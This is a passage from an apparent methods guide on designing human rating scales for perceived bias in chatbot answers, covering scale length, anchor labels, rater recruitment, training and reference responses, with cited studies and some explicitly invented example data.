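| 11 | 2.6 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| 101 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 3.0 |

With a noise of 15, the average of 90 ratings on a ten-point scale is about as precise as the average of 100 ratings on a five-point scale. A ten-point scale needs only about four fewer ratings per 100 than a seven-point scale for the same precision.

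The calculation assumes that the bands are equally wide, that perceptions fall evenly within them, and that rounding errors are unrelated to the rater's noise. Its most important assumption is that raters are equally noisy on every scale. If choosing among ten points raised a rater's noise from 15 to just 15.8, the ten-point scale would lose its advantage over the five-point one. The calculation also leaves out rater severity, which adding points does not correct.

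Finer scales help much more when raters are consistent. Suppose one response seems like a 44 out of 100 and another like a 56, and the raters' noise is only 2. On a five-point scale, nearly everyone gives both responses a 3. Even a thousand ratings won't reveal the difference, because rounding removes it from nearly all of them. On a ten-point scale, nearly everyone gives the first response a 5 and the second a 6.

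With a noise of 15, the five-point scale does show the difference, because raters spread out over several points and the averages come to about 2.7 and 3.3. Having many ratings per response therefore justifies a finer scale mainly when raters are so consistent that rounding is the largest remaining error.

Extra scale points are also more useful when the difference to be detected is small, though only modestly so when raters are noisy. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance, the usual standard, of detecting a difference of 3 out of 100 between two versions of a model's answer, with different raters for each version. With a noise of 15, that takes about 450 ratings per version on a five-point scale and about 407 on a ten-point scale. Saving 43 ratings per version is worthwhile if the ten-point scale doesn't make raters noisier.

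### Points that raters don't use

Raters who can't distinguish ten levels of bias still have to choose a number. Some choose 5 whenever they are unsure, and some avoid the ends of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, many write only multiples of 10, which turns it into an eleven-point scale. The clustering of ratings on a few favorite numbers is called heaping.

*Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?* (Dawes, 2008) compared how many points people used when they answered eight questions by telephone on a five-, seven- or ten-point scale. According to Lewis and Sauro, people used an average of 2.9 of the five points, 3.6 of the seven and 4.0 of the ten. Doubling the scale from five points to ten therefore added about one point to the average number used.

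Lewis and Sauro reply that the share of points used is a poor measure of whether people can tell the points apart. Someone who answers eight questions on a 101-point scale can use at most 8% of it, however carefully they answer. MeasuringU, which published their article, also found that people as a group used every point, even on eleven-point questions. A group can use every point even if each person uses only a few, because one rater may stay between 2 and 5 while another stays between 6 and 9.

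Here is an invented set of 200 ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, from raters who all scored the same responses:

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 14 | 10 | 18 | 12 | 52 | 16 | 30 | 34 | 4 | 10 |

A researcher can check data like these in five ways:

- **Compare each bar with its neighbors.** The 5 has 52 ratings, and the points on either side average 14. To see whether this is a habit or a real cluster of moderately biased responses, draw a histogram for each response. If 5 sticks out even for responses that most raters place near 2 or 9, it is a habit.
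- **Look for nearly empty points.** Only 2% of the ratings are 9s, fewer than the 10s. Raters who see extreme bias seem to jump straight to the end. If both 9 and 10 were empty, the responses might simply not be very biased, and adding a deliberately extreme one would show whether raters are willing to use those points.
- **Count round numbers on long scales.** If raters used every number from 0 to 100 equally, about 11% of ratings would be multiples of 10. If the share is 80%, the scale is effectively much shorter than it looks.
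- **Draw a histogram for each rater.** Note the lowest and highest points each person used and how many different ones. This is informative only if everyone scored a reasonable number of the same responses.
- **Compare neighboring points using other people's ratings.** Take all the responses that someone rated 6 and average everyone else's ratings of them, then do the same for 7. The average should be higher for 7. If it isn't, the distinction between 6 and 7 may be meaningless.

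A researcher can also merge pairs of points (1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on) and rank the responses again. If the ranking and the margins of error hardly change, the extra points added little. Merging points after the fact is common, and was done with the Measuring Hate Speech data. It doesn't show exactly how people would have answered on a five-point scale, but it requires no new ratings.

### Two recent studies that compared scales

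Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether people and LLM judges agree more on some scales than on others. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, covered sentence similarity, toxicity, moral decisions, truthfulness, summaries and general answers. The students used each scale in a separate session, with about a week or more between sessions.

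The researchers compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores match exactly.

| Scale | Students and models, all items | Toxicity | General answers | Reliability of the students' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.862 | 0.517 | 0.957 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.832 | 0.570 | 0.941 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.834 | 0.470 | 0.953 |

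Overall, students' and models' ratings were closest on the 0 to 5 scale and furthest apart on the 0 to 10 scale, but the difference was small in practical terms. The average gap was 11.1% of the range on 0 to 5 and 12.2% on 0 to 10. The results also varied by task, with 0 to 10 working best for general answers and 0 to 100 for similarity between sentences.

The study is weak evidence against ten-point bias ratings because raters could give fractions on every scale. Someone who wanted a level between 3 and 4 could write 3.5. The experiment therefore compared ranges of numbers, and it can't show what happens when raters have only five or ten answers to choose from.

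The participants also did not rate bias. The closest quality they rated was toxicity, because its instructions mentioned stereotypes and prejudice, and the three scales gave similar results for it. The poor results of the 0 to 10 scale also came largely from the six men. The reliability of their average rating fell from 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.836 on the 0 to 10 scale, while the women's stayed at about 0.93. A difference that depends so much on six people may not appear in another group.

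Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, shortened two of their scales after paid pilot studies. Their annotators read a conversation, then compared the next turn a person had written with one from a model. The researchers kept five points for similarity of content but cut the scale for similarity of style to three, because pilot participants found five more confusing. They used only yes or no for whether the model's turn was reasonable. Annotators thought a reply either made sense or didn't, and they struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable.

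The same could be true of some kinds of bias. Whether a chatbot refused to discuss the minimum wage is nearly a yes-or-no question, so a ten-point scale would mostly add noise. One-sidedness comes in degrees, since a response can leave out one argument or all of them. A short pilot in which a few raters explain their choices as they make them would show which questions need a longer scale.

### Why multiplication doesn't convert scores

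Doubling a score from a 1 to 5 scale does not correctly convert it to a 1 to 10 scale. Suppose one study gives a model an average bias score of 3 on the first scale, and another gives a different model a 6 on the second. Doubling the 3 would make the models look equal, but it turns the 1 to 5 scale into one from 2 to 10. A response with no perceived bias would get a 2 instead of a 1, and the middle of the scale would be 6 instead of 5.5.

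The formula 1 + 9 × (score − 1) / 4 converts scores from a 5-point scale to a 10-point scale by matching the ends, so 1 stays 1, 3 becomes 5.5 and 5 becomes 10. But it assumes that everyone who gives a 5 out of 5 would also give a 10 out of 10. If a 5 instead corresponds to the top fifth of perceived bias, it covers both 9 and 10 on the longer scale, and the best conversion is 9.5. Which conversion is right depends on how people use the two scales.

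Colman, Norris and Preston (1997), in *Comparing Rating Scales of Different Lengths*, had 227 people rate shops, restaurants and public transport on both five-point and seven-point scales. To convert a five-point score to a seven-point score, they recommend multiplying it by 1.47 and subtracting 0.40. This turns a 3 into 4.0, while multiplying by 7/5 gives 4.2. The equation explained 84% of the variation in the seven-point ratings, but 75% when the researchers applied it to a question about promptness of service.

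Multiplication predicted individual ratings about as well as the other formula, because people's answers on the two scales varied far more than the formulas' predictions differed. Averages over hundreds of ratings vary much less, so an error of 0.2 in an average could look like a real difference between models.

Scores from different scales may not match even after a sensible conversion. Li and colleagues converted each LLM judge's scores to a common range from 0 to 1 and compared them across the three scales. The average agreement was 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for general answers. Some of that mismatch may be randomness in the judges' output, which would appear even if they used the same scale twice.

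Another option is to standardize the scores by subtracting each study's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This can show which responses stand out within a study, but it gives both studies an average of 0, so it hides whether one model seemed more biased overall. An equation based on restaurant ratings isn't suitable for comparing overall levels of bias either, so it is better to have one group of people rate the same responses on both scales and work out the conversion from their answers.

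### A rule of choice

For a direct question about the amount of bias, seven points are a sensible default, and five are nearly as good. Agree-or-disagree statements should have five. A question about which side a response favors works well with seven points from −3 to 3. Yes or no is enough when raters only have to say whether something happened. If the budget allows, adding raters will usually improve the results more than adding points.

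A ten-point scale is easiest to justify when a researcher wants to compare new ratings with existing ones from 1 to 10, because changing the scale would create the problem of converting between the two. In a new study, it is justifiable if the question is directly about an amount and a pilot shows that raters use most of the range and mean different things by neighboring points. The case is strongest when raters who score a response twice give it nearly the same number, and when the differences of interest are too small to show up on a seven-point scale.

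## Writing the anchor labels

Anchor labels are the words next to the points on a scale that help raters decide what a score means, such as a 4 or a 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. A scale may have labels only at its ends, such as "not at all one-sided" and "completely one-sided", or at every point.

The end labels set the range that raters have in mind. If 10 means "extremely one-sided", one rater may picture a campaign leaflet and another the most slanted chatbot answer they have seen, so the second rater will give more 10s. The label "presents only one side's arguments" leaves less room for such differences.

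The labels between the two endpoints change the distances between points. Suppose a response about the minimum wage seems moderately one-sided to a rater. If the labels on a five-point scale are "not at all", "slightly", "moderately", "very" and "completely", the response gets a 3. If they are "not at all", "very slightly", "slightly", "moderately" and "completely", it gets a 4. On the second scale, the step from 4 to 5 covers much more perceived bias than the step from 2 to 3, so averages can be misleading.

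Raters may also take the labels as a hint about what is normal. *Between two minds* (Bottoni and Aizpurua, 2025) lists "middle means typical" among the rules of thumb people use to interpret survey questions. If the middle label is "very biased", a rater who is unsure may conclude that most responses are very biased and choose that label.

### Numbers also act as labels

The numbers on a scale can change what its labels mean. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey in which 1,032 German adults rated how successful they had been in life. All used an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", but it was numbered 0 to 10 for some and −5 to 5 for others. On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% chose one of the six lowest points, compared with 13% on the −5 to 5 scale. With both scales recoded to run from 0 to 10, the averages were 6.4 and 7.3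 respectively.

The researchers think people took 0 to mean a lack of success and −5 to mean failure. People might also be reluctant to give themselves a negative score, but that can't easily explain the results of the other two experiments. In one, 101 students rated either their own success or their parents'. The scale with negative numbers raised the average from 7.04 to 8.13 for parents and from 5.96 to 7.38 for the students themselves. In the other, 22 students read a stranger's rating of satisfaction with their health and guessed how often that person had seen a doctor in the past month. The average guess was 2.2 visits if the rating was −4 on the scale from −5 to 5, and 1.0 if it was 1 on the scale from 0 to 10, although both ratings are one step from the bottom.

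Negative numbers don't always push answers upward. Bottoni and Aizpurua analyzed a survey of 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain about the effects of climate change, whose scales ran from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". When people rated the effect on the world, 82% chose a point below the middle on the scale from −5 to 5, compared with 71% on the scale from 0 to 10. A likely reason is that most people expected harm and could express that clearly with a negative number. The differences between the averages were small (0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations).

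It's hard to predict which way changing a scale's numbers will move bias ratings, but the numbers should at least fit the question. Negative numbers suit a question about which side a response favors. A scale for the amount of bias should start at 0 or 1, because a rater might take −5 to mean "biased the other way".

Whether a scale starts at 0 or 1 may also affect how people answer. Bottoni and Aizpurua describe an experiment in which Pew Research renumbered a seven-point question about political ideology from 0–6 to 1–7. Fewer people then chose the midpoint, and more chose the lower end. Labeling the 1 "not at all one-sided" is therefore especially important on a scale from 1 to 10, since respondents could otherwise read a 1 as a small amount of bias.

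### How the other responses affect a rating

Raters also compare each response with the others they have read. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory describes how such comparisons affect ratings. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), who applied the theory to social judgments, describe a compromise between two tendencies. People tend to use equal parts of the scale for equal parts of the range they perceive, and to use each part of the scale equally often.

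*Theories of Contextual Judgement*, a set of notes on the subject, gives the formula as:

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

J is the judgment, from 0 to 1. R is the response's position in the range:

R = (its value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

F is its position in the ranking, where the lowest response has rank 1 and N is the number of responses:

F = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

The weight w shows how much the range matters compared with the ranking. The notes put it at about 0.5.

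Suppose a rater would perceive the one-sidedness of a response about the minimum wage as 50 out of 100 if they read it on its own, but they read it in a batch of six. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rating is 9J + 1.

| Batch | One-sidedness of the six responses | R | F | J | Rating of the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly balanced | 10, 15, 20, 30, 50, 90 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 6.9 |
| Mostly slanted | 10, 50, 70, 75, 80, 90 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 4.2 |
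| Mostly balanced, nothing extreme | 10, 15, 20, 30, 50, 60 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 8.2 |

The same response gets about a 7 in a batch of mostly balanced responses and about a 4 in a batch of mostly slanted ones. If the most extreme response in the balanced batch is a 60 instead of a 90, the first rating rises to about 8.

Good end labels can remove part of this effect. Suppose they are so clear that every rater pictures the full range from 0 to 100, whatever is in the batch. Then R is 0.5 in all three batches, and the ratings become 6.9, 4.2 and 6.9. These ratings no longer depend on the most extreme response in the batch, but they still depend on the ranking. The response would get a 5.5 every time only if the labels also led raters to ignore the ranking (w = 1).

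The example assumes that w is also 0.5 for bias ratings and that the rater knows the whole batch before rating anything, whereas real raters learn what the batch is like as they go. Still, the theory gives a good reason not to compare two models' scores if one model's answers were rated alongside balanced answers and the other's alongside rants. Each rater should see a similar mix, or at least the same few reference responses (fixed texts that everyone scores).

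### Labeling every point or only the ends

Most studies find that ratings are more reliable when every point has a label. *Should I label all scale points or just the end points* (Maitland, 2009) reviews this research. In one analysis of American election surveys, the reliability of seven-point questions was 0.719 with full labels and 0.506 with labels only at the ends. The two groups contained different questions, 11 in one and 26 in the other, so labels may not explain the whole gap. A larger analysis, of 1,023 survey questions, also found that full labels improved reliability, but it found no significant effect on validity.

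Labels seem to help less educated people most. They can also keep a scale's appearance from influencing answers. In experiments Maitland describes, the color of the shading on a web scale changed people's answers, but not when every point had a label. This could matter for a rating website that colors its scale from green to red.

Numbers without words can also be harder to use. In *Rating-Scale Labeling in Online Surveys* (2020), Menold used eye tracking and found that people took longer to choose a point when the scale had numeric labels instead of verbal ones. In further experiments, answers were less reliable with numeric labels.

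Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010), in *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles*, found drawbacks to full labels as well as benefits. They randomly assigned 1,207 Dutch-speaking men in Belgium to agree-or-disagree scales with four to seven points. Some scales had labels at every point and some only at the ends. The results for five and seven points were:

| Scale | Gave same-direction answers to opposite statements | Agreed they would like to try the product |
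|---|---|---|
| Five points, ends labeled | 22.8% | 24.5% |
| Five points, all labeled | 10.5% | 38.6% |
| Seven points, ends labeled | 38.4% | 27.3% |
| Seven points, all labeled | 14.9% | 42.7% |

With full labels, people were much less likely to contradict themselves, for example by agreeing both that they loved a brand and that it was very bad. They also chose the end points less often. But they agreed with more statements overall, which raised apparent demand for the product by about 15 percentage points.

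In a second experiment, 226 British people said how much they liked activities such as going to the gym, and how likely they were to do each one in the next two weeks. Liking explained an average of 47% of the variation in likelihood when only the ends of the liking scale had labels, and 36% when every point did. This evidence for labeling only the ends isn't strong, because people gave the likelihoods as percentages from "definitely not" to "definitely will", which is also a numeric scale with labels only at the ends. Some of the stronger relationship could come from people using two similar scales in similar ways, although Weijters and colleagues think this is unlikely.

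The rise in agreement shouldn't affect a direct question such as "How one-sided are the arguments in this response?", because it doesn't ask anyone to agree. The shift away from the ends of the scale might still affect it, and the most slanted responses would then get lower average scores on a fully labeled scale. A researcher who switched to one could mistake that drop for an improvement in the model.

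None of these experiments asked people to rate texts for bias. For scales with five to seven points, the advantage in reliability still seems a good enough reason to label every point, provided the labels are clear.

### Three designs for ten points

A ten-point scale can have labels at the ends, at a few points or at all ten.

Labeling only the ends is the easiest design, and it keeps the numbers looking evenly spaced. But raters must then decide for themselves what the other eight points mean, so a 4 may mean "nearly balanced" to one rater and "clearly slanted" to another. The end labels should describe fixed limits, which is why Maitland recommends "completely dissatisfied" over "dissatisfied" and why "completely one-sided" is better than "one-sided".

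Labeling a few points helps raters interpret the middle of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, labels at 1, 4, 7 and 10 are evenly spaced, but labels at 1, 5 and 10 are not. The main risk is that raters favor the labeled points. If nearly everyone chooses 1, 4, 7 or 10, the scale in effect has only four points.

A middle label must also have only one meaning. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), non-expert reviewers rated AI-written research plans on seven-point scales with labels at 1, 4 and 7. The label at 4 was "neutral or partially acceptable", so a reviewer with no opinion and one who had found serious but fixable faults could both choose it. Agreement about quality was only 0.11, where 1 is perfect, though labels with two meanings are only one possible cause.

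Describing all ten points gives raters the most guidance, if they read all the descriptions. *How Do Respondents Attend to Verbal Labels in Rating Scales?* (Menold, Kaczmirek and colleagues, 2014) reports two eye-tracking experiments with 47 people each, one using five-point scales and the other seven-point scales. Labeling every point made answers more reliable, but people seemed less likely to look at any given label when there were more of them. With ten descriptions, raters might read a few and guess the rest.

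Ten good descriptions are also hard to write. Maitland quotes the survey researcher Floyd Fowler's view that it is difficult to find adjectives for more than five or six points. People don't agree on the order of English words for moderate amounts, such as "somewhat", "fairly", "rather" and "quite". Suppose that 90% of raters would put any two neighboring labels in the intended order, and that mistakes about different pairs are independent. Five labels form four neighboring pairs, so 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of raters would have the whole scale in order. Ten labels form nine pairs, so 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% would.

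A researcher can avoid vague adjectives by describing the text itself, for example "leaves out one major argument" for a 3 and "leaves out two" for a 4. Raters will then mostly count arguments, which is a reasonable way to analyze a text but doesn't measure how biased the response seems to them. Leaving out one crucial argument may seem worse than leaving out two less important ones, but these labels would force raters to score it as less biased.

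Four labels are probably the best compromise for a ten-point scale. Labeling only the ends is reasonable when the new ratings must be comparable with older ones from a scale labeled that way.

### Testing the labels

Before using a set of labels, a researcher can print them on cards without numbers, shuffle them and ask 20 or 30 people to put them in order. If many people swap two labels, the researcher has to drop one of them.

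To test the spacing, the same people can mark where each label belongs on a line from 0 ("none") to 100 ("the most possible"). Here are invented results for a six-point scale:

| Label | Median position | Step from the label before |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all one-sided | 2 | |
| Slightly one-sided | 18 | 16 |
| Somewhat one-sided | 32 | 14 |
| Moderately one-sided | 41 | 9 |
| Very one-sided | 78 | 37 |
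| Completely one-sided | 98 | 20 |

The labels are in order, but "somewhat" and "moderately" are close together, and there is a large gap between "moderately" and "very". The researcher could drop "somewhat" and try "considerably" after "moderately". If people place it near 60, the steps between labels become 16, 23, 19, 18 and 20, which are nearly even. The spread of people's marks also matters, because a label with a median of 41 is not much use if half the marks are below 25 or above 60.

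Placing words on a line is different from using them to rate a response, so the pilot should include some real ratings. Maitland suggests asking people to think aloud as they answer, which can reveal, for example, that someone takes "completely one-sided" to mean "completely false".

Maitland also recommends item response theory, a family of statistical models that can estimate the thresholds between points. The threshold between 6 and 7 is the level of perceived bias at which a rater becomes more likely to choose 7 than 6. Thresholds should rise along the scale. If the one between 6 and 7 is lower than the one between 5 and 6, then 6 is not the most likely choice at any level of bias, and the label for 6 may need rewriting. Estimating nine thresholds takes many ratings, so a small pilot may only be able to test the order and spacing of the words.

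### The labels in the CAB study

Ratings can be hard to interpret when the labels mix two qualities, as they did in a human study by Staab and colleagues. The study was meant to check the LLM judge behind CAB (Counterfactual Assessment of Bias), their benchmark of matched questions. They recruited 75 people through the crowdwork platform clickworker, gave each person 15 questions, and planned for three people to rate each question.

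For each question, raters saw one summary per group of users. A language model wrote each summary, condensing three answers into about six bullet points. Raters then scored the difference between the groups from 1 to 5. They also scored whether the question justified the difference and whether the answers acknowledged bias.

Each survey also included an attention check with two identical summaries, one for a man and one for a woman. The correct rating was 1, for no difference, but 26 of the 75 people gave a different rating. The researchers excluded them and two others who had given nearly the same rating throughout, which left 47.

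These 47 people rated 352 questions, with about two ratings per question. For questions with more than one rating, the standard deviation averaged 0.8, which is large on a five-point scale. Two raters differed from each other about as much as a rater differed from the judge, so the researchers concluded that the judge behaved like an average rater.

On average, people gave higher ratings to the questions that the judge had scored higher. But they rated the questions with low judge scores higher than the judge did, and those with high judge scores slightly lower. The judge gave only three questions a 5, so the comparison at the top of the scale is especially uncertain.

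The raters and the judge had different labels (shortened here):

| Point | Raters, scoring "difference" | Judge, scoring "bias" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No difference: answers effectively equivalent | No bias: answers equivalent |
| 2 | Minimal: minor wording differences, no meaningful bias | Minimal: slight differences, no harmful bias |
| 3 | Moderate: noticeable differences that may indicate bias | Moderate: noticeable differences suggesting some bias |
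| 4 | Significant: clear differential treatment | Significant: clear differential treatment |
| 5 | Severe: explicit stereotyping or unequal treatment | Severe: explicit discrimination or stereotyping |

The labels at the low end of the raters' scale describe the size of the difference between responses, while those at the high end describe whether it shows bias. Size and bias don't always match. If a Muslim and a Christian ask for holiday dinner ideas and get entirely different menus, raters could give a 4 or a 5 for the size of the difference, or a 2 because it shows no bias. If two users get identical career advice, except that the woman's answer includes an extra sentence saying women are bad at negotiating, raters could give a 2 because the difference is small, or a 5 because it is an explicit stereotype.

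The two sets of descriptions are similar, but raters were instructed to score differences whether or not they were justified, while the judge was instructed to look for unwanted bias. A rater could therefore correctly give the dinner menus a 4 while the judge correctly gave them a 2. Another problem was that raters had to say whether there was a "significant difference", when "significant" was also the label for a 4.

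The question about acknowledgment had a worse fault, because its instructions conflicted with its labels. Raters had to choose a number "depending on the active acknowledgement of the difference", which suggests that 5 means the most acknowledgment. But the label for 5 described biased answers with no acknowledgment, so some raters may have used the scale backward.

The labels could have caused some of the compression in the difference ratings. If raters weren't sure whether to judge size or bias, they may have chosen a number in between. Staab and colleagues suggest that people disagree about how severe a bias is, and that the summaries lost some detail. Missing details could explain why people rated the most biased answers lower than the judge did. They don't explain as easily why people rated the least biased ones higher, unless the summaries exaggerated small differences.

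Careless or unskilled raters would also compress the results, because random answers average about 3 whatever the question. Someone who picks one of five points at random has a one-in-five chance of passing the attention check. If all 26 people who failed were answering at random, six or seven of the final 47 (14%) probably were too. If everyone else had agreed exactly with the judge, questions that the judge scored 1 would then average about 1.3, and those it scored 4 would average about 3.9. Errors by the judge would add to the compression, since some of the questions it scored 1 probably deserved a 2.

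The study can't separate these causes, because every rater was a crowd worker who read summaries and scored "difference", while the judge read full answers and scored "bias". An easy first step would be to have the judge score the same summaries with the raters' labels and instructions. If its scores also became compressed, the raters' skill couldn't be the whole explanation. A fuller experiment would randomly assign people to summaries or full answers and to "difference" or "bias" labels, with some trained raters in each group.

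### A faulty set of labels and a corrected one

Suppose a researcher writes these labels for the question "How one-sided are the arguments in this response?"

| Point | Faulty label |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fair and accurate |
| 2 | Slightly one-sided |
| 3 | Somewhat one-sided |
| 4 | A bit one-sided |
| 5 | Neutral |
| 6 | Moderately one-sided |
| 7 | Leans left |
| 8 | Very one-sided |
| 9 | Extremely one-sided and offensive |
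| 10 | Pure propaganda |

Several of these labels describe something other than one-sidedness. A balanced response with a wrong figure can't get a 1, because that label requires accuracy. A polite response that gives only one side's arguments doesn't fit the label for 9. The label for 7 describes a left-leaning response, so a response that leans right by the same amount has no matching label.

"Neutral" belongs in the middle of a bipolar scale. This scale is unipolar, and a rater who sees no slant could choose either 1 or 5. *Verbalization of Rating Scales Taking Account of Their Polarity*, a study of seven-point scales, warns that a middle label may bias the answers if it doesn't match the type of scale.

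The labels are also poorly spaced. "A bit" comes after "somewhat", though many people would say "a bit" means less, and three of the first four labels describe nearly the same amount of bias. The top label, "pure propaganda", implies an intent to deceive, so raters may avoid it even for a response that leaves out one side completely. The scale would then effectively end at 9.

A corrected version has four labels, all about the same quality:

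| Point | Corrected label |
|---|---|
| 1 | Not at all one-sided: treats the main sides equally fully |
| 4 | Somewhat one-sided: argues for both sides, but one gets clearly fuller treatment |
| 7 | Very one-sided: mentions the other side but hardly argues for it |
| 10 | Completely one-sided: gives only one side's arguments |

The instructions would add: "Use the numbers in between for responses that fall between two descriptions. Don't consider whether the facts are correct, whether the tone is polite or whether you agree." Raters would also have a "can't tell" option.

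For the answer that lists four arguments for raising the minimum wage and one against, a rater using the faulty labels could reasonably choose 2, 3, 4, 6 or 7. With the corrected labels, most raters would probably choose something from 4 to 7, depending on how much space the opposing argument gets and how strong it seems. Raters should still have room to disagree, because the question is about how one-sided the response seems.

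The corrected labels also need a pilot test, in which people should place them near 0, 33, 67 and 100 on the line. If people place "somewhat one-sided" at 45, the steps from 1 to 4 cover more perceived bias than the steps from 4 to 7, and the description for 4 should be milder. If raters hardly use the numbers between the labels, the same four descriptions can go at 1, 3, 5 and 7 on a seven-point scale.

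## Recruiting, training and calibrating the raters

Even with a precise question and clear labels, the ratings depend on who the raters are, what they learn before they start and what they know about the model.

### Whose perception to measure

A perceived-bias score reflects the perceptions of a particular group of people, so the researcher should name that group before recruiting anyone. It could be American adults, a chatbot's current users or the people a response is about. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a project on the harassment of women journalists in which women journalists labeled the messages.

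If the researcher doesn't define which population the raters should represent, the average score describes whoever signed up. Suppose supporters of a higher minimum wage rate a response 3 out of 10 for bias on average, and opponents rate it 7. A sample with 80% supporters averages 3.8, while an evenly divided one averages 5. The researcher can check for this problem by weighting the ratings to match the intended population and seeing whether the average changes.

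Quotas prevent much of this by fixing how many people from each group take part. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* set quotas for combinations of age, sex and party on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The study filled every quota except those for men aged 55 and over, which fell less than 10% short. Even with quotas, volunteers are not a random sample, because people who answer surveys for money may use chatbots more than others of the same age and party.

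The quotas should also hold for each response. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of offensive-language ratings, points out that raters can resemble the population across a whole dataset but not on individual items. Suppose half of a large pool supports a raise, and each response gets four raters at random. Only 37.5% of responses will get two raters from each side, and 12.5% will get four from the same side. In the example above, those one-sided responses would average about 3 or about 7, depending on which side the raters came from. A researcher can detect this by checking whether responses rated by more opponents of the raise get higher scores.

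Assigning two supporters and two opponents to every response solves that problem, but four people can't represent a population. Röttger and colleagues think it takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds, to get a representative picture of opinion about one item. They cite a study in which 641 people rated the toxicity of only 15 examples.

### Instructions and practice

Instructions should define the quality that raters are judging and specify what they should ignore. Otherwise, raters answer different questions. One sign of this is a response that gets many 2s and many 8s, although political disagreement among raters can produce the same pattern. Asking a few raters to explain their scores helps to distinguish the two causes.

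Even with identical definitions, the layout of the screen can change the results. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 Americans label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned people to five versions of the task, all with the same tutorial and with definitions that people could reopen at any time. People labeled 26.8% of the tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, and 33.5% when they answered the hate speech question for all their tweets before starting on offensive language.

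There was no correct answer to show which version worked best. The labels were also yes-or-no, so the effect on a ten-point scale could be larger or smaller. Still, a researcher who wants to compare this year's bias ratings with last year's should keep the screens the same.

Practice items let raters try the scale before their answers count. Raters who skip them learn what the responses are like as they go, so they may judge the first few by a different standard from the rest. If they do, the same response will get different ratings depending on whether it comes early or late.

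Small teams often use practice items to reach a common standard. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters separately score the same ten model responses from 0 to 3, then discuss any gap of two points or more. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters scored five voice assistant sessions alone, met with a moderator to settle unclear cases, and then scored 209 sessions. They recorded their shared interpretations only informally and left the written rubric unchanged. A fourth rater who had only the rubric might have scored differently, so it is better to add such decisions to the instructions.

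### What training does to the measurement

Training raises agreement partly by teaching raters the researcher's definition of bias. If a trainer tells raters to add three points when a response contains the phrase "job killer", their scores will become more alike. But the scores will be a worse measure of how biased the response seems to readers who might not notice the phrase.

Röttger and colleagues showed how much instructions can matter. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone judge whether each of the same 200 Twitter posts was hateful.

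| What the group received | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same definition and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement, while the short definition made no clear difference. A short definition can apparently still shift people's answers, since changing the definition of linguistic bias moved the average rating by 0.8 points in the study by Wessel and colleagues.

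The agreement of 0.78 shows that people could apply the guidelines, not that they personally found the posts hateful. The experiment tested written guidelines rather than feedback, but feedback probably has a similar effect, because a rater who is told "You gave this a 3, but the correct score is 7" learns what the researcher thinks.

Trained coders are the right choice when a company wants to know whether responses follow its written policy, or when a researcher is checking an LLM judge that applies a detailed rubric. A study of whether conservatives and liberals will accept an answer about the minimum wage should recruit ordinary users. Practice items for these users should show the range of responses and how the scale works, without giving "correct" scores. A user who rates the most balanced practice response a 10 may have the scale backward and can be asked to reread the labels.

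A researcher with enough money can use both trained coders and ordinary users. If the coders give a response a 3 and the users give it a 7, the policy may not cover something that bothers readers. No one should be in both groups, since trained raters can't easily go back to reading as untrained ones do.

### Reference responses

Raters can differ widely in how harsh or lenient they are. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), four people looked for straw man arguments among the same 151 items from research papers, and their counts ranged from 7 to 42. A researcher can use reference responses to measure such differences instead of trying to remove them through training.

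The method comes from survey research. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Mexican respondents reported having less say than the Chinese respondents, although Mexico had recently voted out its ruling party in a free election and China had held no such election.

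Participants also rated how much say five fictional people had, each described in a short passage called an anchoring vignette. One vignette was about Moses, who lacks clean water, can't vote and "suffers in silence". Of the Chinese participants, 40% rated their own say below Moses's. When the researchers compared each participant's self-rating with their ratings of the vignettes, the ranking of the two countries reversed.

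For bias ratings, chatbot responses take the place of the vignettes. Suppose every rater scores a mildly one-sided reference, a strongly one-sided reference and a target response, all from 1 to 10. King and colleagues' simple recoding replaces the target's score with its position relative to the references:

- 1 = below the mild reference
- 2 = equal to the mild reference
- 3 = between the two
- 4 = equal to the strong reference
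- 5 = above the strong reference

Here are four invented raters:

| Rater | Mild reference | Strong reference | Target | Recoded target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
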